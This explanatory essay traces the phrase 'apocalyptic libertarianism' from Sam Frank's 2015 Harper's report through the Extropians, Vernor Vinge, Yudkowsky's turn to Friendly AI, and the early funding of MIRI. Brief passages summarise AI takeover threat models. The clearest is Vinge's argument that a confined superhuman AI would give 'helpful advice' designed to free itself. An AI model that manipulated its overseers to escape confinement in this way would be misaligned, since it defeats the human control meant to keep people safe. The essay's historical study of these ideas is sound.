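# Apocalyptic libertarianism in Silicon Valley and concern about artificial superintelligence

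## What does "apocalyptic libertarianism" mean, and who used the phrase?

"Apocalyptic libertarians" is a label for a loose group of technologists, investors and writers, most of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, who are said to distrust the state and to expect that machines far smarter than people will soon transform or end human life. The phrase comes from "Among the apocalyptic libertarians of Silicon Valley", the subtitle of *Come With Us If You Want to Live*, a long report by the writer and editor Sam Frank in Harper's Magazine (2015). Nobody Frank quoted used the phrase.

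Libertarianism is the view that individual liberty and property come first and that the state should do very little or not exist. Libertarians range from those who would keep the courts, the police and an army to anarcho-capitalists, who would leave even those to private firms. "Apocalyptic" describes expecting an imminent event to end the present order, through catastrophe, deliverance or both. In everyday speech the word refers only to catastrophe, but the wider sense is more useful here because several of the people discussed were looking forward to the event.

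Nearly the same words appeared earlier in Cato Unbound's *Post-Apocalyptic Libertarianism* (2007), which was about the libertarian movement and not about computers. In it, Brink Lindsey, then vice president for research at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued that the modern movement began as "a prophecy of doom". The economist Friedrich Hayek warned of a road to serfdom, Ludwig von Mises held that no compromise between the free market and socialism could last, and the novelist Ayn Rand wrote a fantasy about what follows when a society gives up on individualism. Lindsey thought that expecting imminent ruin made libertarians unwilling to compromise and more concerned with keeping the remnant pure than with winning converts. But the ruin did not happen, and a long boom followed the recession of 1982 even though big government remained. Lindsey advised libertarians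 to settle for incremental progress.

In Lindsey's sense, the state causes the catastrophe, so the libertarian politics and the prediction of catastrophe are a single idea. The connection to libertarianism is much less obvious in the 2015 sense, where machines cause the catastrophe.

### Where Frank went

Frank, a self-described democratic socialist, joined the Occupy Wall Street protests in October 2011 and spent part of a night in a holding cell after a march onto the Brooklyn Bridge. Some months after the police cleared the protesters' camp, Frank found a blog where Blake Masters, a Stanford law student, was posting notes on lectures by the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Frank found the rhetoric repellent and kept reading. This background helps explain why Frank asks throughout the report who gets to decide about the future and who is left out. That question is more about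 elites and democracy than about the size of the state.

In June 2013 Frank went to the Global Future 2045 congress in New York. Its theme was the next stage of human evolution, and its funder wanted to speed up what he called cybernetic immortality. These are transhumanist ideas, based on the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits. The keynote speaker was Ray Kurzweil of Google, who had popularised the idea of the singularity, a predicted point at which machines smarter than people make further change too fast or strange to foresee. Kurzweil expects it in about 2045 and thinks people will merge with their machines and flourish. In the lobby Frank met Michael Vassar, who was less optimistic and had been president of the Singularity Institute until 2012.

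That institute had just changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who never attended high school and taught himself, had founded it in 2000. A month after the congress, Frank visited its offices in Berkeley to interview him. MIRI works on the existential risk from AI. An existential risk is any danger that could kill all humans or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Yudkowsky had also started LessWrong, a website of essays and discussion about how to reason well. The rationalist community grew up around the site and has worried about AI from the beginning.

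The next day Frank joined a long-weekend workshop of the Center for Applied Rationality, a sister organisation of MIRI that teaches techniques for clearer thinking. The guests were mostly in their twenties and included mathematicians, software engineers, financial analysts, and people from Google and Facebook. One was a devotee of Ayn Rand, and another was a student whom Thiel had paid to leave college and start a company. Classes ran for about six hours a day and covered cognitive biases, habit training and ways of examining one's own goals. The "Day of the Idealist" followed in January 2014, a gathering in an Atherton mansion where start-up founders and futurists set themselves "mega goals" for the year.

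The report opens and closes on the East Coast with Ethereum, a then-unreleased project to run contracts and whole organisations on a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep and check, so that no bank or government has to vouch for it. At a meeting in Manhattan in February 2014, a volunteer explained the "distributed autonomous organization", a program that would sell a service, pay its own costs and run indefinitely with nobody in charge. A man in the audience asked how much "Skynet risk" there was, referring to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The volunteer joked that the code could contain an instruction to quit if Skynet appeared. This exchange is the only point in the report that directly connects the apocalyptic and libertarian halves of the label, by raising the possibility that software meant to free people from banks and states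 might itself get out of hand.

### The danger they had in mind

Yudkowsky worries that an AI could become good enough at programming to rewrite its own source code. Each new version would be a better programmer than the last and could make further improvements, until the result was a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Yudkowsky calls this sudden jump "foom". What such a machine does next depends on its goal, and intelligence alone does not give it a good one. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this with a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. Given enough power, it would use the matter in human bodies to make them, even if it were merely indifferent to people. On this view, somebody has to work out how to give an AI human values before anybody builds one that can improve itself.

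Frank pointed out that AI researchers at the time had no consensus that such an explosion of intelligence was possible, or that a heroic team of rationalists was the best defence against it. More important for the label, the argument never mentions government, so a socialist or a libertarian could accept or reject all of it. The proposed rescue does look libertarian, since it relies on a small private group of mathematicians, philosophers and programmers and involves no ministry or treaty, but a private institute was also what Yudkowsky had available.

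The end point looks much less libertarian. In 2004 Yudkowsky had proposed that a safe superintelligence should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Frank doubted that even one person's wishes would cohere in this way. If humanity's wishes did, a single machine would carry out a single plan for everyone, which is an odd goal for an opponent of central planning. Some LessWrong readers had noticed this, including one Frank quoted, who wrote in the site's survey that "every optimizing system's a dictator".

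### How well the label fits the people

The report focuses mostly on six people. Frank interviewed Yudkowsky, Vassar and the inventor of Ethereum, Vitalik Buterin, and relied on the public statements and writing of Thiel, Masters and the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan.

Thiel wrote in 2009, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible," and he went on to look for freedom in cyberspace, in outer space and in settlements on the sea. This strategy of leaving a political order instead of trying to change it is usually called exit. In the Stanford lectures, Thiel presented company founders as the people who would have to rescue the future, since nobody else would. The report has much less about his views on AI. Thiel met Yudkowsky at a dinner in 2005, and Yudkowsky invited him to speak at the first Singularity Summit, but Frank gives no statement by Thiel that AI might kill anyone.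 Even the "libertarian" part of the description later became doubtful, judging by the title of *Wait, Wasn't Peter Thiel a Libertarian?* in the libertarian magazine Reason.

Masters is the closest match. On his blog's "About" page, he described his politics as libertarian, named Hayek, and linked to LessWrong. His motto was a call to program the mind, change the body and cure death, followed by "Extinction is approaching. Fight it." This is weak evidence of an opinion about AI, because the motto came from a science-fiction role-playing game and doesn't specify what would cause the extinction.

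Srinivasan's idea is purely about exit, and it doesn't involve AI or depend on computers becoming more intelligent. A talk at the start-up school Y Combinator had earned him the nickname "Silicon Valley secessionist". In an essay for *Wired* in November 2013, he predicted that online communities would come together in the physical world on a growing scale until they could form a new nation of emigrants.

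Yudkowsky and Vassar are the reverse case, because both plainly feared an AI that people could not control, but neither tells Frank what he thinks the state should do. Yudkowsky had at first wanted to bring the singularity forward by twenty years and save humankind with it, but had since come to think that the machine would need the right values built in. Vassar spoke of several "countdowns" running at once, including one to environmental ruin or nuclear war, one to a general breakdown of civilisation, and one to an AI beyond anybody's control. Frank says that both men, and Thiel, "take it on faith" that corporate capitalism, left alone a little longer, will bring abundance. That may be a fair reading, but a person can expect markets to make everyone rich and still want taxes, courts and safety inspectors. Frank instead pressed Vassar on elitism. Vassar thought that only about one person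 in three thousand still had the reasoning skills that civilisation needs, and that such people ought to lead the way through a "fairly total" cultural transition between 2020 and 2035.

Buterin, then about twenty, was the clearest avowed libertarian Frank interviewed, and also called himself a cautious anarcho-capitalist. He had read Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the long fan fiction that drew many readers to the site, which he thought was "a really good book". When Frank asked him about Skynet, he answered, "A fun joke." If libertarianism and concern about superintelligence went together naturally, one would expect Buterin to hold both.

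His libertarianism was also milder than the word suggests. In December 2014 he and Frank held a public conversation in New York, which Triple Canopy, the magazine where Frank was an editor, published as *Decentralized Autonomous Society*. Buterin explained crypto-anarchy, the idea of an economy of encrypted and pseudonymous dealings in which reputation replaces law and the government cannot interfere. He called this the "party line" and said experiments would have to test its merit. He expected the new organisations to partly hollow out both the state and big companies, but thought democracy would last for a very long time because it guards against very bad decisions. He was interested in a currency that would pay everyone an equal amount, and allowed that government programmes might have to top it up. The two did not discuss AI catastrophe.

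The crowds are harder to classify than the individuals. Frank wrote that nearly everyone at the rationality workshop found politics "tribal and viscerally upsetting", and they soon returned to philosophy and mathematics. Someone who avoids politics could be a libertarian or could have no real political views. Not all the guests took AI very seriously. A German student named Benja gave humanity only about a 30 percent chance of surviving another century without an intelligence explosion, but admitted that part of his brain called this "crazy talk". Frank's roommate, a Google scientist who worked on neural networks, had come on a whim and found the company nice but a little weird. The mood was more partisan at the Day of the Idealist. "Everyone was a capitalist; everyone was postpolitical," Frank reported, and one young man said that nobody has a right to housing and that programmers are the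 people who matter.

Whoever wrote the subtitle may also have had another upheaval in mind. Frank describes a forecast then common among venture capitalists and in the technology press, in which software drives prices down, large states lose their customers as any clumsy monopoly would, and citizens shop among countries for the best-run one. There might be some civil wars along the way, but corporations would keep things stable. During the American government shutdown of October 2013, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that a shutdown of companies would bring down the stock market, whereas when the government closes "nothing happens". This outlook is thoroughly libertarian and also expects the present order to end soon, but it involves no superintelligence. The label fits Srinivasan if "apocalyptic" refers to the end of that order and Yudkowsky if it refers to death by machine, in which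 case the two men would have little in common besides the word.

### What Frank and the rationalists said about it

The report drew more than 150 comments on LessWrong, including some from Frank. In the first of these, Frank explained that someone else had written the headlines, but accepted that readers would see them first and judge the piece by them. Frank saw LessWrong, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality not as typical of Silicon Valley, but as an important corner of Bay Area thought that outsiders ignored or misunderstood. A passage about ordinary start-up culture that might have made this contrast clear had been cut in editing. Frank was still troubled by the way the community combined universal aims with elitism.

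An event notice supports Frank on the headline. Before the report came out, the Swiss Institute's *Decentralized Autonomous Society*, which announced the conversation with Buterin, described the forthcoming piece as being about unfriendly AI, rationalism, Harry Potter fan fiction and "crypto-anarchism". The notice listed these as separate subjects, did not suggest that they form one creed, and did not use the word "libertarian".

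Several readers disliked the political label. One asked whether the site should do more to publicise its surveys, in which liberals were the largest group and socialists were about as numerous as libertarians. The *2012 Survey Results* reported 36 percent liberal, 30 percent libertarian and 27.5 percent socialist. Another replied that publicity would change nothing, because readers of a magazine like Harper's take liberals for granted and find libertarians strange, so a visible minority of libertarians will always make the headline. Someone else suspected that leaders such as Yudkowsky and Vassar were more libertarian than the members.

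The commenter who defended Frank best in the thread conceded part of the complaint. He or she argued that Frank had mainly described the rationalists as "post-political", which is fair to a site with the slogan "politics is the mind-killer", and had kept "libertarian" for Thiel and the cryptocurrency developers, who were libertarians by any standard. The commenter added that most of the liberals and socialists on LessWrong did nothing political that mattered, whereas Thiel had real influence. This is a serious point, because counting a movement's members and looking at who holds power in it can give different answers about its politics, and both can be right.

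Readers also disagreed about the tone. Some found the piece affectionate, and one praised its "sardonicism without sneering". Others thought the remarks about twitching eyelids and ill-fitting jackets came close to character assassination.

### Four claims in one phrase

Much of the disagreement over the label arose because the two sides were arguing about different claims. The phrase contains at least four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

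One claim is that the same people distrusted the state and expected superhuman AI to transform or destroy the world. Researchers can test this with surveys and biographies. The report in Harper's Magazine offers little evidence for it, since only Masters, among its six main figures, shows signs of both views in his own words.

Another concerns money, and here the report is much more suggestive, because Thiel's name comes up almost everywhere in it. He had invested in Vassar's medical company, he funded a research group whose founder taught at the workshop, an employee of his firm was at the mansion in Atherton, and Buterin was soon to receive one of his fellowships. But having a common patron does not prove that these people shared a creed. An investor can fund things he half believes in or people he merely finds interesting, and those who take the money need not share his politics.

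A different claim, about ideas, is that libertarianism and the fear or hope of superintelligence support each other, so that a person who accepts one has some reason to accept the other. Whether this is true doesn't depend on how many people hold both views. The two outlooks share a doubt about the foresight of large institutions and a hope in small groups of unusually capable people. There is also an obvious tension between them, because if a single careless laboratory could kill everyone, the case for letting laboratories do as they please looks weak. A consistent libertarian then has to decide whether this is the exception that justifies force.

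The last claim is that the movement works like a religion. Frank hints at this throughout, calling Vassar an "eschatologist", a student of last things, among the "acolytes of eternal life". A 2017 Hedgehog Review essay on Thiel and Elon Musk was blunter, finding "a more basic belief in technological salvation" beneath Thiel's enthusiasm for technology. How much such comparisons prove depends on how strictly one defines "apocalyptic". *The Challenges of Ideal Theory and Appeal of Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, by the political theorist Ben Jones, proposes that scholars call secular thinkers apocalyptic only where they refer openly to religious apocalyptic thought and its appeal, as Friedrich Engels did. That rule would exclude most of the rationalists in Frank's report, because they argued from probabilities and source code, but it would include Thiel, who later discussed the Antichrist by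 name.

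## How did libertarians come to expect superhuman machines?

In the late summer of 1988, two graduate students in Los Angeles published fifty copies of a magazine called *Extropy*, their word for the opposite of entropy. They were Max T. O'Connor, a philosopher from Bristol, and Tom W. Bell, who also wrote as T. O. Morrow. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes the first issue as a wild mix that included life extension, machine intelligence, space exploration and alternative social systems. O'Connor soon renamed himself Max More, as a "constant reminder to keep moving forward", according to *The Politics of Transhumanism* by the sociologist James Hughes. The readers who gathered around the magazine called themselves Extropians. They were probably the first organised group that both opposed the state and expected superhuman machines, a generation before Harper's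 Magazine named the combination.

The hostility to government was thorough. Extropy's fifth issue alone included "Deep Anarchy", "Arch-Anarchy" and "Our Enemy, 'The State'", according to the contents list in Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki page. In a passage from "Deep Anarchy" that a list member reposted in *Deep Anarchy List Created* (2000), More makes fun of anarchists who join the Libertarian Party to bring the system down. Extropy's *Arch-anarchy* (1990), published anonymously, calls for freedom from the laws of nature as well as those of governments, and describes God as something that people will one day create. More and Bell debated the idea with its author in the next issue.

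### Order without a planner

In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) made the main argument for joining the two outlooks. A spontaneous order is one that nobody designed, such as a language, a crystal or a free market. It appears when many separate elements follow the same rules. In a market the rules are property rights, beginning with self-ownership, and prices give people the information they need about one another's wants and costs. Following Hayek, More argued against central planning on the grounds that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people and much of it is tacit, meaning that they could not put it into words even if they wanted to. Government statistics come late and need correcting. More thought that planners would fail however much data-processing power they had.

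That last claim seems to conflict with the expectation of superintelligence, since a mind far beyond the human might be just the planner that Hayek's followers said could not exist. But More pictured AI as a self-organising system rather than a planner. He described how engineers set up an artificial neural network and give it feedback, and the network adjusts the strength of its connections until it can recognise patterns, without anyone writing rules for recognising them. The brain has no central processor either. Mark Miller and Eric Drexler, whom More cited, had proposed that pieces of software should own their data and bid against one another for memory and disk space, and More expected such internal markets to coordinate the parts of an artificial mind.

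To a reader of Hayek, then, AI was a further stage of the process that had already produced species and economies. Max More traced belief in God and belief in socialism to the same mistake, a failure to see how complex things can arise without a designer. He suggested this might explain why so many Extropians were both atheists and supporters of the free market.

The analogy explains how a mind might come about, but not what goals it will have. A network that organised itself could still impose a single goal on everyone outside it. Evolution, one of More's best examples of spontaneous order, also produced harmful results, such as smallpox.

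More's practical proposals were standard libertarian ones with a longer time horizon. He wanted to abolish the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medicines, and let people experiment on themselves as long as they did not interfere with anyone else. He hoped that space habitats would allow like-minded people to try out their own societies. He left open whether protecting property required a state. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) reported that he proposed privatising the air to deal with pollution.

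### A creed and its revisions

More condensed the outlook into a short statement, *The Extropian Principles*, which he kept revising. Version 2.6 (More, 1996) listed boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Under spontaneous order, he wrote that people were "evolving away from tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system of scattered power that markets would coordinate. He mentioned the singularity only as something that "some of us" foresaw. He wrote that humans would merge with their machines and that new technology "excites rather than frightens us".

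The only apocalypse that More discussed was environmental, and he accused the people who predicted it of hallucinating. He favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" but didn't say who should ensure it. He also opposed letting the state judge whether people's experiments on themselves were safe, and rejected coercion even for "the good of the whole". The Extropian creed of 1996 was therefore apocalyptic only in the hopeful sense, and it had no provision for an experiment that might kill people who never agreed to it.

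That summer Hal, a subscriber to the Extropians' mailing list and almost certainly the programmer Hal Finney, remarked that governments might count as spontaneous orders too. More replied that a spontaneous process can produce results hostile to spontaneous order, and that he could not see what rules, comparable to property and prices, had guided the rise of states. Eight days later he announced that he was dropping the principle of spontaneous order. He explained that most people did not understand the term, and that some might think Extropians approved of every order that arose by itself. The replacement he had in mind was "Self-Ownership", which is if anything more plainly libertarian, so his politics had not changed.

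The version published two years later was milder. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) replaced spontaneous order with "Open Society" and added "Self-Direction". More dropped the remark about leaving democracy behind, praised the rule of law, and wrote that Extropians "do not attach ourselves to any particular laws or economic structures". Christian Transhumanism Wiki's *Principles of Extropy* sets an older version beside a later one that explains the open society as "information and democracy". More still opposed coercive control by experts, so libertarians could accept the new principles, but so could many liberals. One member, Walker (2000), in *v2.5 vs v3.0*, thought they sounded "much more practical and politically correct" but missed the old ones, which Walker had been chanting for years.

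### Vinge and the end of the human era

The reading list that More attached to version 2.6 included works by Ayn Rand and the anarcho-capitalist economist David Friedman, along with books on robots and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. It also included fiction by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University. The essay Vinge presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993 did the most to establish the modern meaning of "singularity".

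In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) extrapolated from the steady improvement of computer hardware to predict intelligence greater than that of humans. He named four ways this might happen: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so together with its users, much closer links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The new minds would then design still smarter ones at a growing pace, much as in Yudkowsky's later "foom". Vinge found this idea in the work of the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had called it an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The closest comparison Vinge could think of was the arrival of human beings, who can test possibilities in their heads without the trials on living animals that natural selection requires.

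Vinge allowed that superhuman machines might prove impossible. Single neurons might do far more computing than most researchers believed, in which case the hardware of 1992 could be ten billion times too weak, and progress would level off before any machine surpassed human intelligence. But if such machines were possible, he thought they would be built even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it, because each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a ban in one country would only let someone else build them first.

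Vinge did not think that people could safely confine a superhuman machine. He compared its position to being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to set you free. The other method was to build rules into the machine's mind, but Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than machines without them, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. He thought human extinction was possible but was not sure it was the most frightening outcome, since human-like minds might also be kept as specialised components of larger ones.

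Vinge had hoped that "intelligence amplification", where people become smarter along with their tools, would be safer than building a superhuman machine from scratch. By the end of the essay he doubted it. He thought evolution had left humans with a deadly attitude to competition, and that a machine might turn out kinder than an enhanced person.

A libertarian would welcome the conclusion that laws cannot stop superhuman machines, but Vinge reached it without mentioning rights. His argument is about a race, so a general or a trade minister could accept it too. It depends on governments being unable to enforce a ban on one another, an assumption he did not examine. It also counts against markets, because competition favors the dangerous machine.

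Vinge's politics are easier to see in his fiction. "The Ungoverned" (1985), which is on More's reading list, is set in a future, stateless Kansas. People there buy protection from competing police companies, and an army invading from New Mexico finds no government to defeat. The story's detective hero returns in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), which won the Prometheus Award, a prize given by libertarian science-fiction fans. In the novel, a few people who were in suspended time when everyone else disappeared return to an empty Earth and argue about what happened. One theory is that humanity passed through a singularity. Vinge thus put a stateless society and the singularity in the same future history, though a reader can enjoy either story without believing in the other's premise.

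### Who met on the mailing lists

The Extropians' list began in August 1991. The cypherpunks' list followed in 1992, for programmers who wanted to use encryption to keep governments out of people's messages and money. Finney and Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and later a legal scholar, were active on both. The Extropians' list also drew Robin Hanson, who worked in AI before becoming an economist; the philosopher Nick Bostrom; and, in the later 1990s, the teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky.

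Reboil lists an article by Finney on electronic cash in the magazine's tenth issue and one by Szabo on smart contracts, "Building Blocks for Digital Free Markets", in the sixteenth. Finney received the first bitcoin payment in January 2009, and "smart contracts", Szabo's phrase, became the usual name for the contracts that run on Vitalik Buterin's Ethereum. Hanson wrote about "idea futures", which people now call prediction markets. People would bet on disputed questions of science and technology, such as when cheap space launches would arrive. Policymakers would use the odds as a consensus, and people with careless opinions would lose money.

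Libertarians had political reasons to like digital cash, smart contracts and idea futures, which bypass banks, courts and committees of experts respectively. But cryonics and machine intelligence promised longer life and greater minds, which a socialist could want just as much. The subjects sometimes overlapped, as when Hanson, Finney, Szabo and Drexler discussed automated police and defence systems in a forum in the magazine. According to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, a later version of Hughes's history, the roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote speech at the first Extropian conference in 1994, on how robots would inevitably supersede humans.

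The Observer (1995) called the Extropians "a loose association" and listed libertarians among the members, along with programmers, philosophy graduates and scientists. That seems about right, although nobody surveyed them and their magazine mostly reflects what its editors liked. Bostrom, who did as much as anyone to bring the subject into universities, was not a libertarian. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was more politically mixed. He later wrote about the "singleton", a world order with one decision-maker at the top, which he thought might do good as well as harm. Hughes, who became the association's director, was on the left and wanted universal health care and public access to enhancement. Outsiders noticed the free-market wing first, and in 1995 two British critics named a similar mixture of ideas "the Californian Ideology".

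In December 1998, a list subscriber called Zenarchy imagined a superintelligence that would let everybody practise any morality at home but let nobody force theirs on others. This is more or less a libertarian constitution enforced by a machine. Yudkowsky, who was nineteen, rejected the idea, replying that the singularity was "a gigantic tidal wave and it does not turn to our wishes".

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

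The day before, Yudkowsky had been arguing with Bostrom, who pointed out that some very intelligent people are wicked and that a mind may know what is good without having any motive to do it. Bostrom therefore wanted designers to build strong moral drives into a superintelligence, including a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". Programmers would make mistakes in any values they wrote down, and the mistakes might grow as the machine developed. With too rigid a definition of "human", for example, the machine might keep people alive for ever and forbid them to relieve their boredom. He wanted an AI that looked for correct answers, including moral ones, and thought built-in constraints had about a 1 percent chance of leading to "paradise" rather than extermination. He also thought delay could only make matters worse.

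In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build a superhuman machine. Brian Atkins provided the start-up money, years before any gift from Peter Thiel. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, one of a series of 2008 essays about what followed, Yudkowsky recalls having believed that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, since it would understand morality better than people do. It then occurred to him that even if life had no meaning and nothing was right, some people might still prefer that an AI not kill them.

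Yudkowsky's answer was that if nothing is right, then respecting people's preferences isn't right either. But people with such preferences would have a reason to fight his project and support a rival. Atkins, who was paying for the work, presumably also wanted to live even if the universe was meaningless. Yudkowsky felt that he owed his donor honesty about this, so he began designing a fallback morality in case the machine found none of its own. He then had to treat putting a morality into a program as an engineering problem. By 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treated benevolence as something designers have to produce, which was close to what Bostrom had told him three years earlier.

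Eliezer Yudkowsky changed his mind slowly. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, an essay in the Sequences, describes him conceding a 10 percent chance that he had been wrong, then 20, while still planning to start coding as soon as the institute had the money. Even in 2002 he was not sure that the old plan would have failed. Readers' comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, another essay in the series, refer to a realisation in "late 2002", so the date usually given, 2001, falls partway through the change. He finally accepted that intelligence and goals are separate. In principle, someone could reverse the goal of a superintelligence that pursues good ends without altering its intelligence, and nothing in that intelligence would correct the change.

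He was a little unfair to his younger self when he later said he had assumed that AI could not be dangerous. In his messages of 1998, he admitted that he did not know what the new powers would want and saw no reason why they should not flatten anything in their way. He already thought that everyone might die, but only between 2000 and 2002 came to accept that human survival was worth building into AI and that this was a job for programmers.

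Politics played almost no part in this. It began with a question about meaning and preferences, and he had a donor in mind. Politics had more influence on how he responded to the danger once he saw it. In 2001, by his own account, he went back to his old arguments that governments cannot ban or control new technology. In 2008 he still had a libertarian's distrust of government and thought it hard for one to do anything sensible about AI, but he now considered his former hopes for science and private industry "equally wrongheaded".

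Regulation may also have nudged him towards AI. In December 2002, in a remark quoted by one of the commenters, he said he would gladly see research on enhancing human intelligence if somebody offered at least $100 million a year and found a way round the legal problems with the FDA, which More had wanted to abolish. However, he said the main obstacle was lack of public interest.

Yudkowsky was a mild libertarian, as Harper's Magazine could have established. In *Is That Your True Rejection?* (Cato Unbound, 2011), he called himself "a very small-'l' libertarian" and a minarchist, someone who favors a minimal state. According to a summary of the essay on LessWrong, his reason was government's long record of incompetence, indifference and malevolence, which does not depend on any view about AI.

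### From Overcoming Bias to LessWrong

In November 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky started Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human judgement, with support from the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. The three had known one another since the Extropian list and still disagreed about much, including how suddenly AI would overtake people. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is about that question. Yudkowsky posted almost daily for long stretches, and his essays about his change of mind first appeared on the blog.

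Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, argued with Yudkowsky in the comments. Legg said that Yudkowsky's small group was one of many and was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods, so somebody else would probably build a powerful AI first. He would rather make that first system as safe as possible than wait for a guarantee of safety. Vinge had described the same race, and by now Legg and Yudkowsky both took its danger for granted.

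Yudkowsky started LessWrong in early 2009 as a sister site to Overcoming Bias, and his essays moved there. The Extropians had given newcomers a creed that included the free market and a reading list that included Ayn Rand. LessWrong instead offered several hundred essays on probability, bias and AI, which newcomers could finish without forming a view on economic policy.

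## Who paid for the early institutions?

The Singularity Institute, which started LessWrong, was a very small charity for most of its first decade. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) founded it on 27 July 2000, and the Atkinses provided the money. The institute began taking tax-deductible gifts in April 2001. Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* credits the news to "Senior Associate Eliezer Yudkowsky". Foresight is a Californian group that promotes nanotechnology, co-founded by Eric Drexler, whose work on markets inside computers Max More had used. So Yudkowsky already belonged to this circle when he met Peter Thiel at a Foresight dinner in 2005.

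Until then the institute had mostly funded Yudkowsky. In *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong reader with no connection to the institute went through its tax returns and found that it paid Yudkowsky in research grants from 2002 to 2005. According to the returns, no public donations went into the grants, so the money was presumably the founders' own. In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, which had more potential donors. One LessWrong commenter later guessed that Thiel would never have supported the institute in Atlanta.

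Thiel's first recorded gift was an offer to match up to $100,000 in donations between December 2005 and February 2006, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The drive reached that limit, and he joined the board of advisers that February. In 2007 he gave $125,000, less than the combined gifts of two much less famous donors, Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* lists a larger figure for Thiel that year, half of a $400,000 matching fund that opened in May. Both figures could be right, because a matching donor pays only as much as other people give, and some of the money may have arrived later.

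In 2009 a former contractor stole $118,803 from the institute, nearly a fifth of that year's receipts. The money left in the bank was not enough to fund another year's work.

### How much of it was Thiel's?

The best evidence for a single year comes from Holden Karnofsky, a sceptic who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. In February 2011 he interviewed members of the institute's staff, who told him that it had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel (Karnofsky 2011). On those numbers, Thiel supplied between 36 and 50 percent.

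Both sides agreed that the numbers were rough, and the tax return suggests a smaller share. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives revenue of $914,898 for 2010. If Thiel's $250,000 arrived that year, it was 27 percent of revenue and 33 percent of donations. The staff listed four full-time employees, including Yudkowsky at about $80,000 and Michael Vassar at $60,000. Together the four cost about $226,000 a year, which Thiel's gift would have covered.

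The reader who went through the tax returns expected many small donations from enthusiasts but found "a heavy reliance on major donor support". *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an earlier draft, said that the institute could not have provided its services without Thiel's initial support. The finished version omits that sentence, but the claim is probably right about 2006 and 2007. Another donor might have replaced him, though nobody had given on that scale in the five years before Thiel.

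MIRI's dependence on Thiel did not last long. Its *Top Contributors* lists a total of $1,627,000 in gifts from the Thiel Foundation. The institute's revenue from 2010 to 2014 was about $6.3 million. Some of the gifts came outside those years, but even if all of them had come within that period, they would have made up about 26 percent of revenue.

The institute used Thiel's name as well as his money. When Karnofsky complained that few impressive people endorsed its mission, the staff replied that their two biggest endorsers were Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype. Tallinn had spent several days around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had not found one. Karnofsky already knew about Thiel's support and was still unconvinced, but he thought talking to Tallinn might change his mind.

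### The Singularity Summits

The institute was best known to outsiders for its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which it started with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil. The first summit took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Later ones alternated between the Bay Area and New York, and the last was in San Francisco in October 2012. Thiel spoke in 2006, 2007, 2009 and 2011.

The Summits were about technology, but their speakers came from well beyond libertarian circles and disagreed about whether to welcome it. Max More spoke at the first, as did the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who had written a book against enhancing human beings, and the novelist Cory Doctorow. James Hughes, the left-wing historian of transhumanism, spoke in 2007, and Vernor Vinge in 2008. By 2012 the speakers included the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker.

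The Summit was free until 2008, when the institute began selling tickets and seeking sponsors. It first made a surplus in 2010. In 2011 and 2012 the institute earned more than $280,000 a year from its programmes, presumably nearly all of it from the Summit, though the conference also cost a lot to run. According to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Singularity University, a training company that Kurzweil had co-founded, approached the institute in late 2011 about buying the event. The sale closed in December 2012 and brought in "a sizable chunk of funding". The newsletter doesn't give the price, but the institute's tax returns show $332,324 from asset sales in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, much of which probably came from selling the Summit.

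The sale helps explain why the institute's revenue first passed $1 million in 2012, reaching $1,633,946. Donations made up just over $1 million of that. The institute then gave up the conference and the word "singularity", renamed itself MIRI and concentrated on mathematical research.

### Money for the people around the institute

Thiel also paid for projects by people he had met through this circle. Vassar left the institute to start MetaMed, a company that searched the medical literature for wealthy patients. Thiel invested $500,000, and Tallinn also backed the company. Its premise was that people trained in careful reasoning could find treatments that busy doctors had missed. Thiel was also an early funder of Leverage Research, a group that studied psychology and ways of improving the world. Its founder, Geoff Anders, taught at the rationality workshop that Harper's Magazine described.

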